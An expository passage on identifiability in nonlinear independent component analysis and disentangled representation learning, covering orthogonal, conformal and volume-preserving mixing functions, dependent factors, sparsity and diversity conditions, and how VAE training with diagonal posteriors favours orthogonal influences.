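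The round cloud shows that we cannot drop the condition at the surface. If we slowly tip the axis, the model changes continuously, but the influences stay orthogonal and the data stay the same throughout. This is consistent with the theorem because tipping the axis moves the poles, which correspond to faces of the cube.

Without the condition at the surface, the wave equation can have other solutions. Suppose that f leaves the unit square unchanged. The velocities

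X1 = sin(πz1) cos(πz2) and X2 = −cos(πz1) sin(πz2)

satisfy both requirements and keep every point inside the square. They describe a standing wave that mixes the factors, at least to first order. Buchholz and colleagues show in Theorem 5 that such deformations are exceptional for linear functions with perpendicular columns. If the column lengths are independent random draws from a distribution with a density, then with probability one no deformation exists, even without the condition at the surface. A standing wave has to fit a whole number of half-waves between each pair of opposite faces, and random lengths almost never allow this. In the square with equal lengths it does fit, but a first-order solution need not extend to an actual deformation. Buchholz and colleagues expect that it never does for linear functions of this kind, although they could not prove it.

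They also ran a small experiment with two Gaussian factors. The mixing function changed gradually, either as a stretch followed by a rotation or as polar coordinates with changing scales. An invertible neural network started from the correct model and adjusted to the new data in ten steps, with or without a penalty on the orthogonality contrast. Averaged over ten runs, both versions matched the data closely, but only the penalised network stayed near the true factors. The networks received no separate information about a boundary, so the penalty may help under weaker conditions than the theorem requires. However, the experiment used only two simple functions and started from the correct model, so it is only weak evidence of how well a network would find the factors from scratch.

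### Volume-preserving and unrestricted functions

A volume-preserving function has a Jacobian determinant of 1 everywhere. Other researchers had proposed such functions for nonlinear independent component analysis and proved results for them with an auxiliary variable. Buchholz and colleagues show in Theorem 6 that the factors are not identifiable without an auxiliary variable, even if we know their exact distribution. The theorem assumes that the factors' density is twice differentiable with a bounded gradient.

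To construct the spurious solutions, they move the latent points along the contour lines of the density p. With two factors, the velocity is

X = (∂p/∂z2, −∂p/∂z1).

Suppose each point circles along a contour line of the density p, at a speed equal to the steepness of p at that point. Points move faster where the contour lines are closer together, so they never bunch up. The motion therefore preserves both area and the distribution of the factors. If p is proportional to exp(−z1⁴ − z2⁴), for example, neither factor is Gaussian, and the motion eventually carries the point (1, 0) to (0, 1). Moving the points this way for some fixed time and then applying f gives a spurious solution that still preserves volume.

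A modified construction leaves all points near the edge in place, so knowing the model there doesn't help either. At most, we can identify special points. For example, if the density of the factors has a single peak, the mixing function must send it to the peak of the data density.

With two factors, orthogonality and volume preservation each impose one equation on the Jacobian at every point, so the number of equations does not fully explain why orthogonality does better. When the factors are uniform, any smooth map that preserves their distribution also preserves volume. The volume condition therefore excludes none of the alternatives that fit the data, while orthogonality excludes some.

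Unrestricted smooth functions are also not locally identifiable. Buchholz and colleagues show this with a construction by Hyvärinen and Pajunen, which takes a disc inside the unit square and rotates each concentric circle within it by an angle that shrinks smoothly to zero at the disc's edge. Suppose the disc is centred at (0.5, 0.5) and points at distance 0.2 turn by 45 degrees. The point (0.7, 0.5) then moves to about (0.64, 0.64), so both factors change. The uniform distribution stays the same, and points outside the disc do not move. Increasing the rotation gradually from zero gives the kind of deformation that Theorem 4 excludes for orthogonal influences.

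### A proof of full identifiability

In 2026, *Unsupervised Disentanglement Without Compromises* went further than local identifiability. Its Proposition 1 states that independent factors with orthogonal influences are identifiable up to order and separate transformations, without an auxiliary variable or any knowledge of the model near the boundary. The result needs more than these two kinds of independence. Its assumptions are:

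- The mixing function is invertible and analytic, so a power series describes it near every point. It maps the factors into a data space of much higher dimension.
- The factors are statistically independent, at most one of them is Gaussian, and their possible values form a region without holes.
- The columns of the Jacobian are perpendicular at every point.
- If we replace each factor with its percentile, the mixing function extends analytically to the closed unit cube, including its faces, edges and corners. The columns remain finite and linearly independent there. The function may meet this condition only after a rotation of the factors that leaves their distribution unchanged.
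- Two models of the same data never differ by a "purely joint variation".

The condition on the closed cube excludes the round cloud. At the poles, where c is 1 or −1, all longitudes describe the same point, so the longitude column shrinks to zero, while the column for c grows without limit. For a flat ring of data in polar coordinates, the columns stay finite and nonzero on the whole closed square, but the angles 0 and 360 degrees give the same point. The proof assumes that different points on the boundary map to different data points, but the paper does not derive this from the listed condition.

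This condition restricts the theorem to bounded data, because a continuous function on a closed cube has bounded values. The appendix allows unbounded factors, but only if the mixing function compresses them into a bounded region. The theorem therefore does not cover an ordinary linear mixture of unbounded voices, even though linear independent component analysis can separate the voices if at most one is Gaussian. The restriction to bounded data also rules out Gaussian clouds, which the limit of one Gaussian factor could not do. That limit only removes the rotation allowed in the fourth assumption.

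The last assumption concerns the directions in which the factors act. At each data point, the true model and a rival each have a set of perpendicular directions, one per factor, and a matrix R converts one set into the other. If the rival is harmless, R only reorders the directions and changes their signs, in the same way everywhere. The assumption is that if all derivatives of R with respect to each single factor vanish at some point, then all its mixed derivatives vanish there too. This rules out, for example, a rotation by the angle z1z2. At (0, 0), changing either factor alone leaves this angle at zero, but changing both together does not.

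The proof compares the two models on the closed cube, where the transition map sends faces to faces and edges to edges. On each face, one direction of the true model must therefore match a direction of the rival model, up to sign. An edge lies on enough faces to fix all the directions, so R is constant along it. At a corner, all derivatives of R with respect to single factors therefore vanish. The assumption then makes every other derivative vanish there too, and since R is analytic, it is constant throughout the cube.

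But inside the cube, the result depends almost entirely on the last assumption. If a rival meets all the other conditions and is still spurious, R varies somewhere. Because R is analytic, at least one of its mixed derivatives at the corner is then nonzero, and this is the joint variation that the last assumption forbids. A rival that meets the other conditions therefore meets the last one if and only if it is harmless. The assumption presupposes that no spurious solutions remain, which a proof of identifiability should establish.

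For example, the standing wave in the unit square turns the directions, to first order, by an angle proportional to sin(πz1) sin(πz2), which is zero along every edge and positive inside the square. The wave is analytic up to the boundary, preserves the uniform distribution and keeps the columns perpendicular to first order, so only the ban on joint variation excludes it.

*Unsupervised Disentanglement Without Compromises* defends the assumption by appealing to independence of mechanisms. If changing two factors together had an effect that changing either alone did not, that effect would belong to a mechanism with no factor of its own. According to the appendix, the assumption is ultimately a condition on each model separately, and orthogonality is part of the definition of a meaningful factor rather than a property to verify in data. However, R depends on both the true model and its rival,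 so even if we knew the true mixing function completely, we would have to compare it with every rival to tell whether the assumption holds.

The paper also gives a short proof for conformal functions, which it presents as simpler than the one by Buchholz and colleagues. Independence supposedly lets us choose scales for the factors so that the transition map preserves volume. A map that preserves volume and angles is rigid, which reduces the problem to the linear case. This works for factors that are uniform from the outset, and it avoids Liouville's theorem.

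For other factors, switching to percentiles generally destroys the conformality the proof relies on. Suppose that the first factor has density 2z1 between 0 and 1 and that the second is uniform. The percentile of the first factor is z1², so the switch divides the first column of the Jacobian by 2z1 and leaves the second unchanged. The columns, which had equal lengths before, now have equal lengths only where z1 = ½. If we keep the original scales, the transition map is conformal, but its change in volume varies with the densities. Non-uniform factors still require the longer proof by Buchholz and colleagues.

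In August 2026, Forré wrote that nobody has shown that orthogonal columns alone give full identifiability. He does not discuss the new proposition in that passage, but it is compatible with his statement because it adds several conditions to orthogonality. The proposition is also compatible with the impossibility theorem of Locatello and colleagues, which concerns unrestricted mixing functions.

The table gives the results for independent factors without an auxiliary variable. The third column gives the number of equations each class imposes on the Jacobian at every point, for three factors.

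| Mixing functions | Columns of the Jacobian | Equations | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Local isometries | Perpendicular, with length 1 | 6 | Identifiable with at most one Gaussian factor |
| Conformal | Perpendicular, with equal lengths | 5 | Identifiable with at most one Gaussian factor and mild conditions on the densities; two factors need a separate theorem |
| Orthogonal influences | Perpendicular | 3 | Locally identifiable if the model is known near the boundary; not identifiable for rotation-invariant data; otherwise open |
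| Orthogonal influences with the extra conditions of *Unsupervised Disentanglement Without Compromises* | Perpendicular | 3, plus conditions on the boundary and on pairs of models | Identifiable, but the ban on joint variation assumes away the remaining spurious solutions |
| Volume-preserving | Determinant 1 | 1 | Not identifiable, even if the distribution of the factors is known |
| All smooth invertible functions | Linearly independent | 0 | Not identifiable, even locally |

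## Can latent factors be identified without assuming that they are independent?

Every positive result in the table above assumes independent factors, so none of them covers factors that influence one another, like the fork and the knife. If we drop the assumption without replacing it, we can't separate dependent factors even when the mixing is linear. Forré describes factors that fall into groups, with independence between the groups but not within them. We can then recover the groups, but only up to an invertible linear mixture of the factors within each. Some researchers therefore put stronger constraints on the mixing function instead, requiring its Jacobian to have perpendicular columns, sufficiently varied rows, or a particular pattern of zeros.

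### Orthogonal influences and complete combinations

Orthogonality alone isn't enough to identify the latent factors if they may depend on one another. It allows the trivial model in which the recordings themselves are the factors and the mixing function is the identity map.

*Unsupervised Disentanglement Without Compromises* gives a second example, a ball on a playing field. We can describe the ball's position by Cartesian coordinates or by its distance and direction from a fixed point. In both cases, the two coordinates influence the position in perpendicular directions, and both descriptions fit any distribution of positions. If the ball is equally likely to be anywhere on a rectangular field, assuming independence favours the Cartesian coordinates. If we don't assume independence, we need another reason to prefer them.

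The paper instead assumes that every combination of factor values is possible. Formally, the factors must fill a bounded region that becomes a box when we stretch each factor separately. Suppose the field measures 100 by 60 metres and we measure distances from a corner flag. Every horizontal position of the ball can occur with every vertical one, so the Cartesian coordinates meet the condition. The polar coordinates don't, because the ball can be 110 metres from the flag only in directions between about 25 and 33 degrees from the long side. For javelins that land in a marked sector, between 60 and 100 metres from the thrower, the polar coordinates meet the condition and the Cartesian ones don't.

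The region has to be bounded because an unbounded plane looks the same after any rotation. If the ball could be anywhere in the plane, every pair of perpendicular axes would allow all combinations of coordinates.

Proposition 2 states that even dependent factors can be identified, up to their order and a separate transformation of each, if their influences are orthogonal and their combinations are complete. Like the result for independent factors, it also assumes that there is no "purely joint variation."

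The idea of replacing independence with a condition on possible combinations is older. *Disentanglement of Correlated Factors via Hausdorff Factorized Support* (2022) points out that independent factors always meet this condition, but that factors can meet it without being independent. *Interventional Causal Representation Learning* (2022) proves, under further assumptions about the mixing, that bounded factors are identifiable up to order, shift and scale if every pair of them can take all combinations of their values. In the linear case, for example, rotating a square of factor values by 45 degrees gives a diamond, which excludes some combinations.

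Real factors can violate the condition too. *Desiderata for Representation Learning* (2021) gives the example of animal photographs in which rabbits never appear in the sea. *Unsupervised Disentanglement Without Compromises* argues that a heated room on a mountain breaks the usual relation between altitude and temperature. It concedes that observed data may lack such combinations and treats the condition as a property of the underlying domain. However, the proposition starts from the distribution of the data, so the possibility of heating a room doesn't help if the data come only from outdoor weather stations.

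### An exact rival for dependent factors

Without the ban on joint variation, Proposition 2 would be false. Take a square field with sides of length 1, and let the first factor of a rival model be

u = x + 0.2 sin(πx) cos(πy).

This factor is 0 on the left side and 1 on the right side, and its level curves meet the top and bottom at right angles. The curves that cross these level curves at right angles run from the left side to the right, and we can label each one with the height v at which it starts. The curve that starts halfway up the left side ends only about 0.14 of the way up the right side.

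Both u and v run from 0 to 1, and each pair of values corresponds to exactly one position. Their influences are perpendicular everywhere. The rival therefore fits any distribution in which the ball can be anywhere on the field, but changing v alone generally changes both x and y. Replacing 0.2 with any other positive coefficient below 1/π gives another rival.

For small coefficients, this deformation is approximately the standing wave from the discussion of independent factors. There, the wave was known to be a rival only to first order, because the new factors also had to be independent. Once we allow dependence, it becomes an exact rival. Its directions match those of the true model along all four sides and differ everywhere inside, which is the joint variation that the proposition rules out. Orthogonality and complete combinations are therefore not enough to replace independence.

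Conformal mixing functions are rigid enough to avoid this problem when there are at least three factors. Buchholz and colleagues argue that an inversion bends at least one face of a box. Their argument uses only the region that the factors fill, so it also works for dependent factors. *Unsupervised Disentanglement Without Compromises* extends the idea to other known regions, where the factors can be identified up to the symmetries of the region. Balls are an exception, because some inversions map a ball to itself.

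### The experiments with normalising flows

The same paper tests orthogonality on simulated data with 3, 6 or 9 factors. The factors were either independent and uniform or strongly dependent. In the dependent case, a quarter of the probability was spread evenly over the cube so that every combination of factor values was possible. Half of the configurations used conformal mixing functions, and the other half used more general functions with orthogonal influences, built from pieces such as polar, elliptic and parabolic coordinates. Each configuration was run 30 times with a penalty on the orthogonality contrast and 30 times without it, for a total of 720 trained models.

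All the models fitted the data about equally well, but those without the penalty consistently failed to recover the factors, while those with it did much better. Dependent factors were about as easy to recover as independent ones, but recovery was worse with nine factors. For six independent factors, the average rank correlation between true and recovered factors was 0.96 with the penalty and 0.71 without it. An ordinary variational autoencoder, whose training may itself favour orthogonal influences, scored 0.82, and a variant that encourages independence more strongly scored 0.89.

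A high correlation does not establish exact recovery. If the ball's positions are uniform, the factor u above has a correlation of about 0.94 with the true horizontal position. The penalty also improved the paper's stricter measure, which is zero only for exact recovery. But the penalty enforces only perpendicular columns, so it does not penalize alternative factors such as u and v.

Training sometimes produced a latent region that folded over itself. To prevent this, the researchers added a second penalty that keeps points near the boundary inside the expected region. They acknowledge that this requires "mild prior knowledge about the data domain". The experiments also used as many observed coordinates as factors, whereas the proposition assumes many more. The method computes the full Jacobian at every step, which takes too much computation for images.

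### Sufficiently diverse influences

*Diverse Influence Component Analysis* looks at the rows of the Jacobian instead of its columns. Each row lists how strongly the factors influence one observed coordinate, so with d factors and m coordinates we have m points in a d-dimensional space. With two factors, the condition compares these points with a diamond,

|a|/w1 + |b|/w2 ≤ 1,

where a and b are the influences of the two factors on a coordinate, and w1 and w2 set the diamond's width and height. Influences are sufficiently diverse if all the points lie in the diamond and the polygon around them contains the largest ellipse that fits inside it. The polygon may touch this ellipse only where the ellipse touches the sides of the diamond. This last requirement rules out a round cloud of points, which would fit equally well into a rotated diamond.

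The simplest example has four coordinates with influences (1, 0), (−1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, −1), the corners of a diamond. In general, the condition needs at least 2d coordinates, and with exactly 2d, each must respond to only one factor. With more than 2d, every coordinate can respond to every factor. For example, the eight points (±0.9, ±0.1) and (±0.1, ±0.9) satisfy the condition. If we raised the weaker influence above about 0.29 and lowered the stronger one by the same amount, part of the ellipse would fall outside the polygon.

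Each factor must therefore dominate some coordinates, raising some of them and lowering others. Microphones that add voices with positive weights cannot meet this condition, however many there are. Genes are more likely to meet it, because the proteins that regulate them activate some genes and repress others.

The method finds the factors by fitting the data exactly while maximising the average of log det(JᵀJ), which measures the volume that the columns of the Jacobian J span. The absolute values in each row of J must add up to no more than a fixed constant, since otherwise rescaling the factors could increase the volume without limit. In the four-coordinate example, the columns span an area of 2. Rotating the factors by 45 degrees turns the rows into (±0.71, ±0.71), whose absolute values add up to 1.41. Shrinking them to meet the limit of 1 reduces the area to 1. The orthogonality contrast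 is zero for both models, so it cannot distinguish them.

Theorem 3.2 states that if the condition holds at every latent point, maximising the volume recovers the factors up to their order and a separate transformation of each. The theorem doesn't restrict how the factors depend on one another. But its proof rescales each factor separately to make the diamond the same size everywhere, which is possible only if the diamond's width for one factor doesn't depend on the others. The theorem doesn't require this, so the proof doesn't cover cases in which one factor changes how strongly another acts, as when the length of the lamp's arm determines how far a turn moves the lamp.

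The researchers simulated mixtures that satisfied the condition at least approximately and compared four training methods. For five factors and 60 coordinates, the table gives the average R² between true and recovered factors, where 1 means perfect recovery. The factors were dependent in the first two mixtures.

| Mixture | Maximum volume | Orthogonality | Sparsity | No constraint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
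| Linear | 0.92 | 0.66 | 0.63 | 0.42 |
| Linear, then distorted | 0.89 | 0.63 | 0.67 | 0.54 |
| Random neural networks | 0.87 | 0.53 | 0.60 | 0.47 |

These comparisons favour the new method because the data fit its assumption and not those of its rivals. The researchers also tuned the penalties on separate data with known factors, which are unavailable in a real application. With three factors, the new method's R² fell from 0.90 for 40 coordinates to 0.71 for ten and 0.55 for three. With ten coordinates, the sparsity method already did slightly better, at 0.75.

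A test on gene activity used a simulator that the researchers had not designed to satisfy the condition. In 20,000 simulated mouse cells, five regulatory proteins controlled 178 genes. The strong links between proteins and genes came from a database of published experiments, and the researchers added weak random ones. The latent factors were the concentrations of the messenger RNAs that encode the five proteins. The correlation between true and recovered concentrations was close to 1, compared with 0.66 for the sparsity method and 0.57 without any constraint. This is better evidence that diverse influences can arise without design, although the cells were simulated.

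### Structural sparsity

Zheng, Ng and Zhang (2022), in *On the Identifiability of Nonlinear ICA*, use the zeros of the Jacobian. Let F_i be the set of factors that influence coordinate i. Structural sparsity requires that for every factor k there is a set C_k of coordinates whose only common influence is k:

⋂_{i in C_k} F_i = {k}.

Suppose three microphones record three voices. The first picks up voices 1 and 2, the second picks up 2 and 3, and the third picks up 3 and 1. Voice 1 is the only one that the first and third microphones share, and each of the other voices is likewise the only one shared by another pair. With two voices and two microphones, the condition would require each microphone to record a single voice, so there would be no mixing to undo.

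Among the models that fit the data, the method looks for one whose Jacobian has the fewest non-zero entries, because mixing the factors usually fills in some of the zeros. With the three microphones, however, the true Jacobian has six non-zero entries. A Darmois solution has a triangular Jacobian with at most six, so counting entries cannot exclude it.

The theorem excludes this rival with a separate assumption that no zeros arise by cancellation. In the Darmois solution, changing the second recovered factor changes several voices at once, but their effects cancel at the first microphone. Zheng and colleagues say that the assumption almost always holds given enough data. Yet the Darmois solution is always available, and in this example it violates the assumption. As with the ban on joint variation, the result depends partly on a condition on the true model and its rival together.

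The structural sparsity theorem still assumes that all the factors are independent and that there are as many coordinates as factors. Zheng and Zhang (2023), in *Generalizing Nonlinear ICA Beyond Structural Sparsity*, allow more coordinates than factors. They also allow some factors to be dependent, but only if the distribution of those factors varies with an auxiliary variable, and they recover the dependent factors only as a group. *Towards Identifiable Representations under Misspecified Structure* (2026) still assumes either independence or a known auxiliary variable. *Diverse Dictionary Learning* (2026) assumes neither and requires only that every combination of factor values has positive density, but it proves a weaker form of identifiability, which concerns sets of factors rather than each factor separately.

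Zheng and colleagues describe cases where sparsity fails. If the microphones stand close together, each one picks up nearly every voice. A mechanism can also be simple without being sparse, as when countless parallel rays of sunlight determine the angle of every shadow. On drawings of triangles, their method found four factors that looked like rotation, width, height and grey level. They take this as a sign that sparsity may hold in practice.

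### Three readings of one principle

Each of the three conditions is a proposed definition of what it means for the influences of different factors not to "inform" one another. Even some simple linear mixtures satisfy one condition but not another. Each bracket in the table lists the influences of all the factors on one observed coordinate.

| Influences on the coordinates | Orthogonal? | Diverse? | Sparse? |
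|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1), (1, −1), (−1, 1), (−1, −1) | Yes | No | No |
| (±0.9, ±0.1), (±0.1, ±0.9), (½, ½) | No | Yes | No |
| (1, 1, 0), (0, 1, 1), (1, 0, 1) | No | No | Yes |
| (1, 0), (−1, 0), (0, 1), (0, −1) | Yes | Yes | Yes, in the version for more coordinates than factors |

Orthogonality is an awkward interpretation of independence of mechanisms when there are as many coordinates as factors. In two dimensions, for instance, the direction of one factor's influence determines the direction of the other's up to sign. The argument from chance works better with many coordinates, but it conflicts with diversity. If each factor's influence has a random direction, the rows of the Jacobian form a round cloud, which the diversity condition excludes. Diversity and sparsity both depend on each observed coordinate being meaningful by itself, as a gene is. Rotating the data would preserve orthogonality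 but could destroy diversity and sparsity.

### Which assumptions can be checked

We can compute a fitted model's Jacobian and check whether its columns are orthogonal, its rows diverse or its entries sparse. We can also test whether the recovered factors are independent. But we can't run any of these checks on the true model. When there are as many factors as coordinates and the factors may be dependent, no data can rule out orthogonal columns, because the identity map has them and reproduces any data if the factors are the observed coordinates themselves.

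Outside knowledge can help check the assumptions of sparsity and diversity. For example, laboratory experiments can show, without a fitted model, which genes a protein activates or represses. No such experiment could check the assumptions that rule out joint variation and cancellation, because both also concern rival models.

*Desiderata for Representation Learning* presents the occurrence of every combination of factor values as an observable consequence of disentanglement, so a missing combination would count against a learned representation. A wrong representation can still pass this test, as the factors u and v do. Impossible combinations are also hard to tell from rare ones. If we divide the range of each of nine factors into ten parts, there are a billion combinations, and the 10,000 samples in the experiments with normalising flows could cover at most one in 100,000 of them.

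## Does ordinary training produce independent mechanisms?

When many models fit the data equally well, the training method determines which one we get. Standard training methods aren't designed to find models with independent mechanisms, but they could still favour or disfavour them. The evidence is mixed. Besserve and colleagues found that ordinary training can make the layers of a generator more alike, while research on variational autoencoders suggests that it can make the influences of the latent factors more nearly orthogonal.

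### Drift towards equal gains

In their paper on layered generators, Besserve and colleagues study a simplified two-layer network in which each layer multiplies every coordinate of its input by a positive number, the gain. If the layers multiply a coordinate by b and then by a, the data determine only the value c that the product ab should have. Training adjusts a and b to reduce the squared error (c − ab)².

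Gradient descent does this by repeatedly moving a and b a little way in the direction that lowers the error fastest. If the steps are infinitely small and c is known exactly, a² − b² stays constant throughout training, so the final gains depend only on where they started. Stochastic gradient descent, the usual method, takes finite steps and learns c from noisy examples. If the current example has error e and the learning rate is λ, one step gives

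a_new = a + 2λbe and b_new = b + 2λae.

When we square these and subtract, the terms with a single e cancel, which leaves

a_new² − b_new² = (a² − b²)(1 − 4λ²e²).

As long as 2λ|e| is below 1, every step with a nonzero error shrinks the difference between the squared gains. With a learning rate of 0.01 and errors of about 1, each step removes 0.04 per cent of the difference, so half of it is gone after roughly 1,700 steps. The noise keeps individual errors away from zero even when ab is right on average, so the difference keeps shrinking until the gains are equal. Without noise, the errors would vanish once the fit was perfect, and the difference would stop shrinking.

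With several coordinates, each one drifts separately in the same way. Suppose the true layers have squared gains (1, 4, 1, 4) and (1, 1, 4, 4). Each value in the first layer is paired once with each value in the second, so the gains in one layer don't help predict those in the other. The generic ratio is the average product divided by the product of the averages, 6.25/(2.5 × 2.5) = 1. After the drift, both layers have squared gains (1, 2, 2, 4). The products are unchanged, but the ratio is now 6.25/(2.25 × 2.25) = 1.23.

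We can also stretch the first layer, as in the eye generator. If we double the coordinate numbers modulo 5, coordinates 1, 2, 3 and 4 receive the gains of coordinates 2, 4, 1 and 3, respectively. All gains in the table are squared.

| Layers | First layer | Second layer | Both together | Together after stretching the first layer | Generic ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True | 1, 4, 1, 4 | 1, 1, 4, 4 | 1, 4, 4, 16 | 4, 4, 4, 4 | 1 |
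| After the drift | 1, 2, 2, 4 | 1, 2, 2, 4 | 1, 4, 4, 16 | 2, 8, 2, 8 | 1.23 |

The drifted model fits the original data perfectly but gets the intervention wrong. Its layers are copies of each other, so they are far from independent mechanisms. According to Proposition 6 of Besserve and colleagues, we should expect this in general. If the true gains of the two layers are independent random draws, and neither layer's gains are all equal, the drifted ratio approaches E[c²]/E[c]² as the number of coordinates grows. This limit is greater than 1 because the products c vary.

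However, the result depends on the details of the algorithm. In simulations, if we update a first and use its new value to compute the step for b, the drift reverses, with one gain growing and the other shrinking. The proposition also describes layers with one gain per coordinate, whereas a real layer mixes many channels.

As a remedy, Besserve and colleagues alternate ordinary training steps with penalty steps that push the spectral density ratio, the generic ratio for stretching, towards 1. They tried this in 200 small simulations with convolutional layers, starting from the true kernels plus random noise. Without the penalty, the ratio eventually rose far above 1. The penalty prevented this and brought the kernels closer to the true ones, but after very many steps the kernels moved away again. This fits the earlier count of dimensions, since holding a single number at 1 leaves the kernels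 free to drift in most directions.

### Stretching the layers of a face generator

Besserve and colleagues then looked for the same effect in a variational autoencoder trained on CelebA, a dataset of celebrity photographs. They stretched the output of one hidden layer at a time horizontally by a factor of 1.5, passed the result through the remaining layers, and compared the final picture with the original picture stretched by the same factor.

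After 10,000 training iterations, stretching an intermediate layer moved the eyes apart but mostly preserved the width of each eye, as we would hope if one layer places the eyes and later layers draw them. Stretching a later layer, which handles finer detail, caused slight vertical artefacts. After 50,000 iterations, stretching that later layer caused worse artefacts, including periodic patterns like those of the wrong eye generator. The average squared difference from the directly stretched picture also grew during training. When Besserve and colleagues added the spectral penalty to three layers, the distortion grew much less.

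The growing distortion is what we would expect from the drift, and the effect of the penalty makes the connection more plausible. But the calculation covers only plain stochastic gradient descent, and the network was trained with Adam, an optimiser that rescales each step. The measure of distortion is also imperfect. Stretching a face directly widens the eyes, so a generator that correctly moves the eyes apart without widening them would also be measured as distorted. Besserve and colleagues suggest that the intermediate layer did better because it has more channels, which may limit the drift, but they did not vary the number of channels to test this.

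They also computed the spectral density ratio for every filter and the feature map it acts on. In the decoder, which turns latent factors into images, the ratios clustered near 1. In the encoder, which works in the opposite direction, they varied much more, especially in the layers closest to the image. This matches the theory of cause and effect, in which the two directions cannot usually both be generic. The decoder's ratios also suggest that the drift was small in most of the decoder, although a filter with a flat spectrum has a ratio of 1 regardless of how it changes the image.

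### Why a diagonal posterior favours orthogonal influences

The opposite tendency comes from the encoder. Given a data point x, many latent values could have produced it, because the decoder adds noise to its output. The distribution of these values, p(z | x), is called the posterior. It is usually too hard to compute, so the encoder returns a Gaussian approximation q(z | x). For convenience, most researchers give this Gaussian a diagonal covariance matrix, which treats the latent factors as uncorrelated once we know x. Training then maximises the average of

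log p(x) − KL(q(z | x) ‖ p(z | x)),

where KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. The second term is the gap between the training objective and the log-likelihood, and it is zero only if the approximation is exact.

Rolínek, Zietlow and Martius (2018), in *Variational Autoencoders Pursue PCA Directions (by Accident)*, point out that the encoder's diagonal covariance matrix makes the objective depend on the choice of latent axes. With standard Gaussian factors, an encoder that could return any distribution would let us rotate the latent space, undo the rotation in the decoder, and get the same value of the objective.

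To find out which axes win, suppose that the decoder is roughly linear near the latent point, with Jacobian J, and that its noise has variance σ² in every observed coordinate. The inverse covariance matrix of the true posterior is then

Λ = I + JᵀJ/σ².

Each off-diagonal entry of JᵀJ is the inner product of two columns of the Jacobian. In the party example, both microphones pick up both voices, so making the first voice slightly louder and the second slightly quieter leaves the recordings almost unchanged. Given the recordings, the two voices are therefore negatively correlated, and a diagonal approximation cannot represent this. The best it can do is to give factor i the variance 1/Λ_ii, which leaves a gap of

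½(Σ_i log Λ_ii − log det Λ).

When the noise is small, JᵀJ/σ² is much larger than I, and the powers of σ cancel. The gap becomes the sum of the log column lengths minus the log determinant of J, which is the orthogonality contrast. So if two decoders fit equally well, the one whose Jacobian has more nearly perpendicular columns gets the better score. The training objective is the one that Gresele and colleagues used with a penalty weight of 1, although here the penalty was not added deliberately.

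With standard Gaussian voices and columns (1, ½) and (½, 1), the gap is about 0.00005 when the noise variance is 100, 0.11 when it is 1, 0.50 when it is 0.01, and close to 0.51 when there is hardly any noise. The pull towards orthogonality therefore depends on the noise being small compared with the factors' influences.

Reizinger, Gresele and colleagues (2022), in *Embrace the Gap*, prove this for nonlinear decoders. Their theorem assumes as many observed coordinates as factors, an invertible decoder and an encoder flexible enough to find the best diagonal approximation for each data point. As the noise variance falls to zero, the encoder's mean approaches the inverse of the decoder, and the objective approaches the log-likelihood minus the contrast. Some earlier work had expected it to approach the log-likelihood itself. Reizinger and colleagues tested their result by fixing a decoder whose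 columns were not perpendicular and training only the encoder. As they reduced the noise, the objective converged to the log-likelihood minus the contrast.

They also trained complete models on three factors mixed by conformal functions. With less noise, the contrast fell and the recovered factors correlated more strongly with the true ones. Recovery got worse when they added a linear transformation that made the true influences less orthogonal. On simple images of a coloured shape, the best model's factors had correlations of 0.93 to 0.996 with horizontal position, vertical position, size and colour. The theorem doesn't cover images, which have far more pixels than factors, but the contrast and the quality of recovery still moved in opposite directions during training.

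This helps only if the true influences are orthogonal. For Gaussian voices at the party, a variational autoencoder would choose the sum and the difference of the voices, which have no gap. These are the principal components of the recordings, which explains the title of the paper by Rolínek and colleagues, "Variational Autoencoders Pursue PCA Directions (by Accident)".

### Noise, β and the limits of the argument

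Many researchers use a β-VAE, which multiplies the penalty for straying from the prior distribution of the factors by a number β. Allen (2024), in *Disentanglement as Identifiable Pushforward Factorisation*, gives an identity for the best Gaussian posterior at any noise level:

Σ⁻¹ = I + (1/(βσ²)) E[JᵀJ − (x − f(z))ᵀH].

Here Σ is the posterior covariance matrix, H contains the second derivatives of the decoder f, and the average E is over the posterior. A diagonal Σ requires only the average on the right to be diagonal, so overlaps between the columns could still cancel between different latent points or against the second term. Allen sees this as a possible reason disentanglement in these models is so unreliable.

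The full identity holds when the encoder can choose any covariance matrix. If it can choose only diagonal ones, the best variances match the diagonal entries of the right-hand side and place no condition on the off-diagonal entries. The pressure on those entries then comes from the gap, as in the party example.

Because β and σ² appear only as a product, raising β has the same effect on the identity as adding noise. The limit of Reizinger and colleagues requires βσ² to be small, which seems to conflict with the usual practice of raising β to improve disentanglement. Allen argues that a larger β widens the posteriors, so each one covers more of the latent space and overlaps with more of the others. More noise would then weaken the pull at each point but spread it over a larger region. Reizinger and colleagues leave open whether their low-noise regime matches common practice.

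Rolínek and colleagues observed that trained models often encode some latent coordinates very precisely and switch off the rest, which the decoder ignores. The low-noise argument can therefore apply to the precise coordinates even if the model as a whole looks noisy.

Allen's definition of disentanglement requires perpendicular columns and also requires each column's length to depend only on its own factor. The lamp on the swivelling arm fails this second condition. If a function meets both conditions, we can rescale each factor until every column has length 1, which gives a local isometry, the most rigid class in the earlier table. A diagonal posterior encourages the second condition only approximately.

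### Removing the diagonal posterior

If the diagonal posterior causes disentanglement, a more flexible posterior should make disentanglement worse. *Unsupervised Disentanglement Without Compromises* tests this by replacing the diagonal Gaussian in a β-VAE with a normalising flow, which can represent correlated and curved posteriors. The two data sets are dSprites (simple flat shapes) and 3DShapes (rendered objects in a room). The table gives averages and spreads over ten random seeds. The DCI score is 1 if each latent coordinate helps to predict only one true factor. The FactorVAE score measures how well the coordinate that varies least identifies the factor that was held fixed.

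| Data set and score | Diagonal posterior | Flow posterior |
|---|---|---|
| 3DShapes, DCI | 0.53 ± 0.30 | 0.18 ± 0.04 |
| dSprites, DCI | 0.19 ± 0.10 | 0.10 ± 0.03 |
| 3DShapes, FactorVAE | 0.84 ± 0.10 | 0.71 ± 0.08 |
| dSprites, FactorVAE | 0.65 ± 0.10 | 0.60 ± 0.10 |

Variation between random seeds is unlikely to explain such a large drop in the DCI score, though the FactorVAE score on dSprites hardly changes. The diagonal posterior has a spread of 0.30 on 3DShapes, so some of those runs separated the factors well and others badly. A diagonal posterior therefore makes separation more likely but does not guarantee it, which agrees with the large effect of the random seed that Locatello and colleagues found.

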